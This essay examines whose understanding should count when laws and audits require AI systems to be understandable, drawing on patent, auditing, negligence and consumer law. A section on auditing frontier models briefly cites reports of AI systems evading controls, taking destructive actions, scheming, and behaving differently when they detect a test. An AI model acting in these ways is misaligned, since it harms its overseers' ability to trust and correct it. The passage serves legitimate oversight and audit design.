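# Whose understanding counts when audits require AI systems to be understandable

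## What a duty to be understandable leaves open

Laws, technical standards and company policies increasingly require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent, interpretable, explainable or understandable. These requirements have much the same purpose, which is to let the people who supervise an AI system, live with its decisions or check it afterwards know how its outputs come about. But people differ in what they can understand. A tax lawyer can easily follow a tax code that would defeat most taxpayers, so an order to make the code "understandable" settles little unless it specifies which of them must be able to understand it.

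Rule-makers have mostly not specified whose understanding counts. *Transparent AI* (2025) observes that many regulations call for transparency but few define what would count as a sufficient explanation. The US standards institute NIST, in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, wants relevant stakeholders to understand a system's logic and outputs "at levels appropriate to their needs and expertise". NIST thus acknowledges that readers differ but leaves others to work out who they are. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the framework to Canadian law, begins to do so by calling for technical explanations for reviewers, plain language for the people a decision affects, and summaries for oversight bodies.

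### One hiring system, three readers

Software that screens job applicants illustrates the difficulty. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to describe how such software works. It extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, converts them into strings of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each candidate's fit with the job, and ranks the candidates into a shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision. In the version they examine, a large language model from an outside company does much of this work, so even the firm that builds the hiring tool may see little of how a score is produced.

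Suppose the tool gives an applicant a low score and prints a reason. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) includes a realistic example: "The candidate demonstrates limited leadership potential."

This may be enough for the recruiter, who can open the CV, look for management experience, and either agree with the score or overrule it. The rejected applicant cannot tell from the same sentence which part of his CV counted against him, whether a career break played any role, what would have changed the result, or whether he has grounds for complaint. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), which describes a tool built for job seekers, reports that candidates rarely receive adequate explanations of hiring decisions and often need individual feedback.

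An outside auditor wants to know whether the system treats some groups of applicants worse than others, and a one-sentence explanation of one person's score cannot tell her. That explanation may also be inaccurate. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* warns that a fluent explanation can make a recommendation look reasonable without properly attributing the computation that produced it. The paper sketches a speculative remedy, an interface that traces each phrase of a justification back to passages in the CV and to features inside the model.

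If all three readers received the evidence an auditor needs, only the auditor could use it. Punzi and colleagues list the kind of evidence a developer could keep: comparisons of outputs across demographic and linguistic groups, logs, and ablation tests, in which the developer removes one attribute from a CV and records how the score changes. A recruiter between two interviews could not work with this material, and the applicant would not find his own case in it.

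Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) found a similar split in what people ask for in a small study of job matching, *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*. They showed people explanations of job matches as a graph, as text and as a bar chart. Candidates wanted short text that let them judge a match quickly. Recruiters wanted longer text, because it gave them talking points for both sides, and hiring managers preferred the graph. With two people in each group, the study shows that such differences occur but not how common they are. The paper also gives an example that doesn't depend on the sample. A high salary is a good explanation of why a vacancy suits a candidate, but it is useless to the company, which would pay that salary to anyone it hired.

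### Transparency, interpretability, audit and the reference overseer

Transparency means giving people information about a system and its use, though some writers define it more broadly. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the degree to which the design, development and deployment of AI systems are visible and understandable to stakeholders. That definition combines visibility with understandability, but a company may publish a great deal that nobody outside it can understand.

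Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out why a system produces its outputs, so it depends on the person as well as the system. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability exists only for a specific audience, such as engineers, users or the people a decision affects, and is not an intrinsic property of a model.

In an audit, someone independent of the work being examined checks a system or organisation against a stated standard. If that standard requires the system to be understandable, the auditor has to decide whose understanding to look for. Her own understanding is the wrong test if the rule exists to protect applicants or help recruiters, even though it is the obvious one to use.

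The reference overseer is the person or group whose understanding determines whether an AI system counts as understandable. This is a convenient label, not a statutory term. A reference overseer can be real, such as a named recruiter who must sign off on a system, or imagined, such as the "competent recruiter" in a rule that requires a system to be understandable to one.

### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

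The European Union's 2024 AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. In the arrangement that Punzi and colleagues describe, a bank might be the provider of the hiring tool and a human resources department its deployer. Information passes from the maker of the language model to the provider, then to the deployer and finally to the applicant. The Act covers the recruiter's oversight and the applicant's explanation in separate articles.

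Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that covers AI in certain regulated products and AI used for a list of sensitive purposes, including recruitment.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, changed the timetable. The law firm Cooley and a White & Case client alert, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, both give the following dates. The transparency duties of Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of synthetic-content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The main duties apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

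Cooley explains that the delay happened mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The people drafting those standards therefore still have time to say who the reader is.

### Sorting audiences is only a start

Researchers have long known that explanations have different audiences, and several have sorted them. The fullest scheme drawn from legal texts is CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European research centre on regulation, written while the AI Act was still a draft. Its authors went through EU and French rules on algorithms and found four audiences:

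- data science teams, who want to test and improve the system
- the human operators who oversee it
- the people and businesses its decisions affect
- regulators, judges and auditors, who usually look at it after the fact

They also separated four situations in which someone needs an explanation. Designers and testers have plenty of time, and people who challenge or investigate a decision afterwards more or less do too. People who watch a running system, ready to stop it, have very little time, and so do people who must approve each output before it takes effect.

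Other schemes divide audiences differently. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) urge researchers who study the inner workings of AI models to state their audience and the decisions they hope to support. Their examples are developers, deployment engineers, domain experts such as clinicians, and policymakers. All of these people make decisions about a system or with its help, and none of them is in the position of the rejected applicant.

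Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers or policy experts. The groups largely agreed on what transparency is for. But 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of the end-users. These figures measure how well served people feel, not how much they understand.

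A list of audiences defined by role does not establish what each reader knows. CERRE's fourth audience includes a judge, an independent researcher looking for bias and, possibly, the company's own complaints staff. A text written for one of them could easily be hard for another to understand.

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) suggests that even people in the same occupation differ in how well they understand an AI system. Kalff and Simbeck showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first with no explanation and then with one of three kinds. The managers rated each dashboard and judged five factual statements about it, answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Guessing at random would earn about 1.7 points out of five.

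All three kinds of explanation raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard, but they mostly did not improve tested understanding. A list of the system's ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of self-rated AI literacy, including from 2.68 to 2.20 in the middle group. A display of important features helped only the managers who rated their literacy high, raising their scores from 1.98 to 3.35. That gain is somewhat suspect because this group started unusually low. Everyone also saw the plain dashboard first, so practice or fatigue may have affected all the comparisons. Still, "understandable to recruiters" does not specify a single level of understanding.

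In an older checklist, *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) come closer to supplying what is missing. They ask the maker of an explanation method to state who it is for and what level and type of background knowledge that audience needs. They separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the subject, so a doctor can count as an expert in the diagnosis and a layperson about the model.

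### A requirement with the reader left blank

Auditing has a similar gap. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies to distill what any audit of an AI system's robustness, its ability to keep working acceptably when inputs or conditions change, should cover. Their requirements are research-based guidance and have no legal force. Under the accessibility requirement, an audit should check, among other things, that documents use language and detail "suited to the intended audience". Non-technical users should get clear summaries, and qualified users should be able to reach the technical detail.

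Of 128 practitioners who rated this requirement, 81.25% agreed with it. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because people who disagree completely about who should be able to read an audit report can each endorse the requirement with a different reader in mind. One respondent questioned whether accessibility should be as mandatory as the other requirements.

The paper is more specific about robustness than about understandability. Owotogbe and colleagues insist that a robustness claim identify the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the test conditions and the result that counts as acceptable. An image classifier, for example, might have to keep a stated minimum accuracy under visual noise of a stated severity. A claim that a system is robust to "appropriate disturbances" would be too vague. For understandability, they do not specify a reader, a task or a pass mark.

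### What a full specification must fix

A requirement as definite as a robustness claim would have to settle seven things.

1. The population the reader comes from. "Recruiters" could mean everyone who does that job, the staff of one employer, or only those who have completed training on the tool.

2. The reader's knowledge and diligence. Knowledge covers both the subject and the technology. Diligence is how carefully the reader reads: a page that rewards close study may mislead someone who skims it.

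3. One person or a team. Owotogbe and colleagues expect a robustness audit to combine skills in machine learning, software, security, law and the field of use, as the case demands. Few individuals have them all, so a system may be understandable to a team and to none of its members.

4. Permitted aids. The reader might have a glossary, a training course, a colleague to ask, analysis software or another AI system. Each of these lowers the demand on the document and moves some of the reader's trust to the aid.

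5. Time and access. Minutes and weeks are different tests. So are different views of the system: some auditors can only submit inputs and watch the outputs, while others can inspect the model's internal values or the developer's code and records. EU law itself rations access. The maker of a general-purpose model, Punzi and colleagues note, owes its full technical documentation only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and a firm that builds a hiring tool on the model is entitled to a subset.

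6. The task that shows understanding. A reader might have to predict the score of a new applicant, find a planted error, decide correctly when to overrule the system, or state the grounds on which to contest a decision. Someone can manage one of these and fail another. Asking readers whether they feel informed is a poor substitute, given how the German managers' ratings rose while their test scores mostly did not.

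7. The pass mark and who judges it. Somebody must decide how many answers a reader has to get right and what share of readers has to succeed. That could be the provider, an auditor, a regulator or a court. A buyer can also do it by contract. Abbasi et al. (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose that public bodies write minimum levels of explanation into their purchases and verify them in acceptance testing, because a vague clause risks leaving explainability a "best-effort feature".

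These choices interact, and changing one can reverse the verdict. A recruiter with two minutes to spare may not understand a report on how the hiring tool scores candidates, but the same recruiter may find it clear with a free afternoon and a statistician's help. If the requirement doesn't specify such conditions, a provider and a critic can usually each find a reader who supports their view of whether the system is understandable.

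## The skilled expert as the reader

A rule-maker can define the reader as a competent outsider who works in the field, so that neither a provider nor a critic can choose a reader who suits them. An AI system would then count as understandable if that person could do useful work with the documents and access the rule provides.

The case for this standard is mostly practical. Experts carry out audits, so a document they can't use fails its most immediate purpose, even if others understand it. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool could not use an auditor's evidence about the tool himself, so he benefits from it mainly because an expert has read it. An outside expert is also harder to satisfy than the system's own engineers, who can fill gaps in a document from memory.

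Patent law has used a test of this kind for more than two centuries. The US Supreme Court noted in *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) that the earliest US patent statute required a description that would enable "a workman or other person skilled in the art" to make and use the invention.

### Who the skilled person is

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for teaching the public how to make and use the invention. Patent offices and courts judge both sides of this exchange by imagining a skilled person in the invention's technical field, whom US law calls the "person having ordinary skill in the art". An invention doesn't deserve a patent if it would have been obvious to this person, and the inventor hasn't taught the public enough if this person couldn't make and use the invention from the description.

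The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), which instructs patent examiners, treats the skilled person as imaginary and assumes that this person knew all of the relevant art at the relevant time. This is more than any working engineer knows, because the relevant art includes everything in the field as well as work from other fields that is reasonably pertinent to the problem.

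For current US applications, the relevant time is just before the effective filing date, so later discoveries don't count. A companion chapter, the USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement* (2013, since updated), notes that the same description could be inadequate if filed in January 1990 but adequate if filed in January 1996, because knowledge in the field would have advanced.

How skilled is "ordinary"? US examiners and courts use five factors from a 1995 appeal decision, *In re GPAC*:

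- the kinds of problem that people in the field run into
- the solutions that earlier workers found
- how quickly innovations arrive
- how sophisticated the technology is
- the education of the people actively working in the field

Some factors may be missing in a given case, and one may outweigh the rest. Together they describe a working community and can't be reduced to a qualification. In *Ex parte Hiyamizu* (1988), an examiner defined the skilled person as a doctorate-level engineer or scientist working at least 40 hours a week in semiconductor research or development. The patent office's appeal board rejected this definition because credentials do not define the skilled person and nothing in the application showed that the work needed a doctorate. The USPTO also lists people whose view does not count: the inventor, a judge, a layman, experts in remote fields, and geniuses in the field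 at hand.

If a patent doesn't explain how to perform a step, the omission may suggest that practitioners already knew how. If several people reached the same invention at nearly the same time, that is strong evidence of what ordinary practitioners could do. Examiners may also use their own technical expertise to judge the level of skill in the field.

Until 2007, US patent law often treated the skilled person as unimaginative. The appeals court that hears patent cases often required some teaching, suggestion or motivation in earlier work before accepting that combining two known things was obvious. In *KSR v. Teleflex*, a dispute over a car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court found that the appeals court had applied this test too rigidly. It held that the skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", and can often combine the teachings of several patents.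 Later decisions require a court or examiner who relies on the skilled person's common sense to support the point with evidence and a reasoned explanation.

KSR concerned obviousness, but an imagined reader who can make ordinary inferences also needs less explanation. The level of skill assumed therefore affects both whether an invention counts as obvious and how much the patent must explain, which is one reason litigants dispute it.

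When an invention draws on distinct fields, patent law accepts a team as the skilled reader. The description is good enough if specialists in each field could carry out their own part, so no one person has to understand the whole invention. In *Ex parte Zechnall* (1973), the invention combined computing with fuel injection, and the board asked whether a person skilled in electronic computers could make and use it "in cooperation with" a person skilled in fuel injection. The USPTO tells examiners to take the same approach to computer programs that serve another technology, as most applied AI does.

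### How much the inventor must disclose

The duty to describe an invention well enough is called enablement in the United States and sufficiency of disclosure in Europe. The US statute requires a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enables any person skilled in the art to make and use the invention.

This doesn't require a complete manual. A patent "preferably omits" what is well known in the field, and the skilled person may have to do some experimenting. Courts ask whether the experimenting would be undue. *In re Wands* (1988) supplied the eight factors that US examiners still weigh together:

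- how broad the patent's claims are
- the nature of the invention
- the state of earlier work
- the level of ordinary skill
- how predictable the field is
- how much direction the inventor gives
- whether there are working examples
- how much experimentation remains

The Wands invention detected a hepatitis B protein with monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies grown from a single line of cells. Making them involved screening many candidates, and the patent office had rejected the claims. The court reversed because the description gave considerable guidance, the methods were well known, and skill in the field was high. The applicant had also run the procedure three times and obtained at least one suitable antibody each time. Cost and delay alone do not make experimentation undue. In another 1988 case, studies that would take six to twelve months and cost about $50,000 were not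 enough to show undue experimentation.

Descriptions of computer systems have failed for reasons that AI auditors will recognise. In a 1977 case, the description failed because it did not explain what happened inside a box labelled "LOGIC" in a diagram. In a 2001 case about locating underground boreholes, the inventors left out programming details, and the evidence showed that a skilled person would not know how to "compare" or "rescale" the data as the claims required.

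*Amgen v. Sanofi* shows the limits of leaving work to the reader. Amgen had patented a class of antibodies that bind to the protein PCSK9 and stop it from interfering with the body's removal of LDL, or "bad", cholesterol. Amgen disclosed the amino acid sequences of 26 such antibodies but claimed every antibody that performed both functions, potentially millions more.

For the rest, Amgen offered two methods. In the "roadmap," scientists would generate a range of antibodies, then test which ones bind to PCSK9, which of those bind to the right spot, and finally which of those block the protein's harmful action. The other method was to take an antibody known to work, swap some amino acids for similar ones, and test whether the result still worked.

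The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, describing the two methods as "little more than two research assignments". SCOTUSblog, which reports on the Court, explains that a scientist who made all the antibodies the patent covered would also make millions that did not work. An inventor can give a few examples, rather than instructions for every member of a class, if the inventor also identifies a general quality that makes the whole class fit for its purpose. But an inventor who claims a broader class must enable skilled readers to make and use more.

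That reasoning applies well to claims about AI. Suppose a provider claims that a skilled auditor can understand its model because she can query it as often as she likes. Unlimited queries are a roadmap in Amgen's sense. They let the auditor find out for herself how the model behaves, one input at a time. The broader the provider's claim about the model's behaviour, the less a few tested examples support it.

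The way patent practice assigns the burden of proof would need more thought before an audit regime borrowed it. A US examiner starts by accepting the description as adequate and must give reasons for doubting it before the applicant has to produce evidence. An audit regime could sensibly put the burden on the provider from the start, since the provider holds most of the evidence.

### The blood-pressure network

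A Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) applied the sufficiency test to a neural network in *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)* (2020).

The invention was a method for calculating cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps in a given time. It is difficult to measure pressure in the aorta, next to the heart, so the method started with a blood pressure curve taken at the periphery of the body. A neural network converted that curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, and a further calculation gave the cardiac output. The claim specified that the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, were learned.

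The EPO's examiners refused the application as obvious, because an earlier patent document described the same method without the neural network. The applicant appealed. Before the hearing, the Board sent a preliminary opinion in which it newly cited a 2001 conference paper that used a neural network for exactly this conversion, and newly doubted that the application disclosed the invention sufficiently. The applicant answered neither point and asked for a decision on the file. The Board cancelled the hearing and dismissed the appeal on 12 May 2020.

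The Board reasoned that the skilled person must be able to reproduce the invention using the application and common general knowledge. It found that the application's only advice on training was that the input data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, body types and states of health, so that the network would not become specialised. The application did not explain which input data were suitable or provide even one dataset that would solve the problem. The Board therefore concluded that the skilled person could not reproduce the training, and so could not carry out the invention.

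The same gap damaged the applicant's case on obviousness. The applicant had argued that the network gave precise results because it accounted for how pressure waves resonate between the aorta and the periphery. The Board rejected this argument because neither the claim nor the description gave details of training that would produce this effect. Any neural network has learned weights. The Board concluded that the method was only an obvious alternative to the earlier one.

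Hagel, in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*, called the decision a milestone and, to Hagel's knowledge, the first in which a Board rejected an application for failing to disclose training data. The law firm Maucher Jenkins is much less impressed in its commentary, *The misunderstood classic*. It points out that the application described the training data, as pairs of peripheral and aortic pressure signals, and explained at length a type of network that engineers had known since the 1980s, so in its view a skilled person in 2005 could have built the invention. The firm also notes that the Board could have reached the same result without the disclosure point, that the applicant had in effect abandoned the case, and that the US office granted a parallel patent without seeing any enablement problem.

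These are fair criticisms of the decision as a precedent, and the two offices' different conclusions show that offices can imagine the same reader and still disagree. Later cases cast doubt on Maucher Jenkins's further suggestion that the stricter approach some observers feared never materialised. In T 1191/19, as described by the patent firm Keltie, a Board faulted an application on neurorehabilitation for containing no example set of training data. In the EPO's *T 1669/21* (2024), a Board cited the blood-pressure case and rejected all six versions of a patent that used a neural network to assess the heat-resistant lining of metal-melting vessels. By May 2024, according to Reddie & Grose's *EPO examiners now raising insufficiency objections to AI inventions* (2024), ordinary examiners were raising the objection too.

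### Current European guidance on AI disclosures

The EPO has since added this point to its instructions to examiners. According to the 2024 text, as quoted by Reddie & Grose, a disclosure can fail if it doesn't describe the mathematical methods and training datasets in enough detail to reproduce the technical effect across everything the patent claims. Such a description may be "more like an invitation to a research programme", which is similar to the complaint in *Amgen*. If the effect depends on particular characteristics of the training data, the applicant must disclose those characteristics unless the skilled person could determine them without undue burden. The applicant generally doesn't have to disclose the dataset itself.

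The latest edition of the EPO's *Guidelines for Examination in the European Patent Office* took effect on 1 April 2026. According to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, this edition adds that a skilled person who follows the application must be able to repeat the stated results, and that the application must make it "credible" that the invention can achieve its claimed effect. The Guidelines are instructions for examiners, not law.

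Two training runs on the same data commonly produce different weights, but a process can be repeatable in the sense used here without giving identical results. European case law has long tolerated that sort of variation. *Repeatability* (2019), a chapter of the EPO's case-law digest, records that an inventor's example need not be exactly repeatable if the process reliably leads to the desired product.

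Hagel compares this with the way patent offices came to treat software. Applicants once filed source code, but later they only had to describe a program's architecture and sequence of operations so that a programmer could write the code. For AI, the equivalent would be a description of how to choose and process the data. Such a description could also help with audits, where confidentiality often makes the data hard to share.

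### Rebuilding a system without understanding it

A skilled person who can rebuild a neural network may have no idea why it behaves as it does. If the blood-pressure application had perfectly described the data and training, an engineer could have followed the description, obtained a working network, and used it on patients. But if the network then gave a badly wrong reading for one patient, she could not have learned from the description why it happened or which other patients were at risk.

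Patent law allows this because its bargain is meant to spread the ability to make things. The inventor need not understand the result. *Shedding light on the black box*, a sponsored article in Managing IP, discusses networks that are "only partly intelligible even to the applicant". It lists what an applicant might have to disclose: the model's design, the training data and procedure, and settings such as hyperparameters, which developers choose before training begins. All of these go into making the network, but none explains what it has learned. Maucher Jenkins makes a related criticism of the Board. Because the intermediate values inside a neural network generally have no meaning that people can read, the firm argues, it was too much to expect the applicant to explain how the network handled resonance.

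An expert can also understand a system without being able to rebuild it. For example, an auditor who can inspect a large model's internal values, change them and observe the effects may learn why it refuses certain requests, even though she could never afford to train a copy.

AI rules therefore have good reason to borrow patent law's skilled reader, but not the task patent law gives that reader. An auditor who retrained the hiring tool from the developer's records would show that the records were complete, but she would still not know whether a career break lowers a candidate's score. Better tasks would be to predict how removing the break changes the score, or to trace an unexpected ranking to its cause.

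### Relatives in auditing, banking and the AI Act

Financial auditing has a similar imagined reader. International Standard on Auditing 230 and the US standard AS 1215, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), both require auditors to keep papers from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement could understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The US standard also requires the papers to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Under both standards, this reader also has some knowledge of the company's industry, so someone new to banking would be the wrong person to judge a bank's audit file.

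The phrase "no previous connection" is a useful addition to the patent test because it rules out explanations that only make sense to people who attended the meetings. But the reader only has to understand the audit, so an auditor could keep a file that any experienced colleague could follow even if nobody could explain the behaviour of the AI model being audited.

In 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models, US bank supervisors asked banks to document a model so that people unfamiliar with it can understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. They also called for "effective challenge", critical review by informed people who are objective enough to find problems and influential enough to get them fixed, so the reader has to be able to argue with the people who made the model.

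Supervisors have not extended this discipline to the newest systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that the 2026 revision of the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion is understandable, but it means the most developed expert-reader regime in finance does not cover the models that are hardest to understand.

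Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain products before sale. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the training data, the test results, and an assessment of the human oversight the system needs.

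This is fairly close to a sufficiency requirement. The one large difference is that the Act identifies its readers by office and does not say how much they must know about machine learning. Such a reader will not always examine the file, either. Providers of hiring software can generally check their own compliance without a notified body, so the first outsider to open the file may be an authority looking into a complaint.

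### Who reads the evidence on frontier models

Proposals for auditing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have so far focused on what auditors may see. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, Brundage and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels, from limited assurance (AAL-1) to very high assurance (AAL-4). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors would get deep access for engagements lasting months or longer. They would examine the systems as well as governance, risk management, security and safety processes, and could interview staff to learn how those processes work in practice.

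AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is narrower. It gives outside evaluators a checklist for showing that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. It covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

An evaluator with a model and its documentation can test behaviour, but an auditor who can also question the engineers may find out why they trusted one experiment and discarded another. Even so, Bodkin and colleagues found that none of the proposals they reviewed called for auditing the understanding of the people involved. Access makes evidence available to an expert, but someone still has to establish that the expert, or anyone else, has understood it.

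The laboratories' own staff are best placed to read interpretability evidence, because they can work directly on a model's internals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal representations linked to the model's awareness that it was being tested. In some cases, its behaviour became worse. This evidence is valuable because it bears on whether good test results will hold outside the test. But a skilled outsider who has only the card can assess the account but cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights.

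### The GPAC factors applied to a frontier-model auditor

A regulator might want a skilled auditor to be able to understand a provider's evidence that its new language model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. The GPAC factors help describe that auditor.

Bodkin and colleagues list several problems that arise when AI systems do research work: incomplete implementations, destructive actions, evasion of system controls, and signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. An auditor who could only measure accuracy would miss most of these, so a skilled auditor must also know that a model can produce good results for bad reasons.

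The auditor should know the published methods for testing a model's behaviour, examining its internals, and limiting the damage it could do if it is untrustworthy. She should also know how far each method has progressed. Some of these methods, called scalable oversight protocols, are meant for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues, for example, found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

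Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work, meaning they completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Because innovation in AI is this fast, the date at which the auditor's knowledge is fixed matters more than in most patent cases. It would be sensible to use the date of the audit and set a new date for each substantially changed version of the model.

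**Sophistication.** The evidence would probably combine statistics, experiments on the model's internals and training records. This suggests a team like the one in *Zechnall*. Fuel-injection and computer specialists can each do their own part, but the auditors must reach a joint conclusion, so at least one of them needs to understand how the parts relate to each other.

**Education of active workers.** After *Hiyamizu*, "a doctorate in machine learning" would be a poor definition of the skilled expert. A better one would require the team to have used the relevant methods on another model and correctly found a behaviour that somebody had planted in it.

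The regulator could then define its reader as a team that has no previous connection to the provider, has demonstrated skill in testing behaviour and analysing model internals, and knows the methods published by the audit date. The regulator would still have to state how much time and access the team gets.

The definition is workable, but it exposes a problem with any standard of ordinary skill. Patent law requires inventors in young and unpredictable fields to explain more, since the skilled person knows little beyond what the inventor teaches. That works when the inventor has the missing knowledge, but the provider of a frontier model may not know why the model behaves as it does either. Bodkin and colleagues accept this in their proposal, which would not expect developers to explain the root causes of model behaviour or to exceed the industry's prevailing understanding of deep learning.

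If a regulator made the same allowance, some models would pass, but if it required an explanation of root causes, perhaps none would. The auditors could be equally skilled in both cases, so the regulator has to decide what auditors must understand as well as who they are.

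## The ordinary reasonable person as the reader

Even if an excellent audit team were satisfied that the hiring tool treats career breaks fairly, the rejected applicant would still not know why it gave him a low score or whether to complain. Several areas of law therefore choose an ordinary person as the reference overseer, someone without special training who pays a reasonable amount of attention.

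### Why an expert's understanding is not enough

The best argument for this reader is that the person affected by a decision should be able to follow and dispute the reasons for it. An employer that uses software to reject an applicant exercises power over him and owes him such reasons, which an expert can't receive on his behalf. Similarly, a court that delivered its judgment in a language the defendant couldn't read would not have given him reasons he could dispute, even if a professor of that language found the reasoning sound.

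The applicant also knows things that no auditor does. Suppose the tool counted an eighteen-month gap in his CV against him. He may know that he spent those months caring for his father, or that the software misread a date. If nobody tells him that the gap mattered, he has no reason to mention this. Auditors mostly look for patterns across many people, so a system can pass an audit and still be wrong about him.

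The ordinary reasonable person has to decide whether to complain before getting expert help. Few people would hire a data scientist to find out whether they have grounds to dispute a minor refusal.

This argument supports using the ordinary reader as the standard for explaining decisions about people. It is much weaker for evidence that a frontier model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test. In that case, no particular person is waiting for reasons, and an account simple enough for everyone to understand would probably leave out what matters.

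### The reasonable person in negligence

The law's most familiar version of the ordinary person comes from negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause carelessly. Courts decide whether someone was careless by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances.

In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Damp hay can heat up and ignite by itself, and over about five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove that the rick was dangerous. He replied that he would chance it. The rick caught fire and the cottages burned down. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly used his own best judgement, and that he should not be held responsible for the misfortune of lacking the highest order of intelligence.

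The court disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal said that a standard based on each person's judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He held Menlove to the caution that a man of ordinary prudence would observe.

The law ignores the individual's limits in this way for two main reasons. First, a court cannot reliably measure how clever a defendant is, and a standard that moved with his cleverness would leave everyone else unsure what care to expect from him. Second, the damage is the same whatever caused the mistake. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that the slips of someone born hasty and awkward are as troublesome to his neighbours as guilty neglect would be.

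Courts do make some allowances. In *Mullin v. Richards* (1998), two fifteen-year-old schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and blinded one of them in one eye. The English Court of Appeal asked what an ordinary fifteen-year-old would have foreseen. Courts also make allowances for a pedestrian's blindness. But they don't excuse inexperience. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. Lawyers still disagree about whether the reasonable person represents average conduct or an ideal.

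Defining a fixed reader brings some of the same benefits to a duty to be understandable. The provider knows in advance what level to write for, and a critic can't prove that a clear notice breaches the duty by finding one person who misread it.

In a disclosure rule, though, the fixed standard protects the company from the reader's poor judgement, whereas in *Vaughan* it protected a neighbour from Menlove's. A reader who falls below the standard is someone the rule was supposed to help, which is a good reason to make more allowances for readers than for defendants. EU law has partly done so.

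### The average consumer

EU consumer law uses an imagined buyer, the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. The description comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Gut Springenheide* (1998). A German company had sold eggs under a label meaning "six-grain", although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The German court asked whether it should find out what real consumers expected from such a label or use an imagined consumer.

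The Court of Justice told national judges to consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer. A judge who has particular difficulty may commission a consumer poll or an expert report if national law allows it. Judges usually decide without this evidence, which saves money and time but relies on a highly educated lawyer to guess what an ordinary shopper would think.

An Italian court later asked how rational this consumer is supposed to be. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, analyse the Court of Justice's answer from November 2024. When customers signed for a loan, Compass Banca had also offered them insurance against risks unrelated to it. They were free to decline, but the Italian competition authority believed that many saw the loan and the insurance as inseparable. It attributed this to framing, where the way a choice is presented affects what people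 choose, and fined the bank €4.7 million.

The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect research on bounded rationality, which shows that people make predictable errors when making decisions.

The Court of Justice kept its "notional, typical consumer" and still excluded the very credulous or naive, but it denied that this consumer had ever been perfectly rational. Hinrichs and De Hert explain that a *reasonably* well-informed consumer knows only what people can reasonably be expected to know, so a trader who leaves out important information may be acting unfairly, especially in technical sectors where it knows far more than its customers. A *reasonably* observant consumer can have cognitive biases, so a trader who supplies every required fact can still mislead people by giving some facts too much emphasis.

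The risk of a bias is not enough to condemn a practice. The practice must be shown to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, adds that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always unfair.

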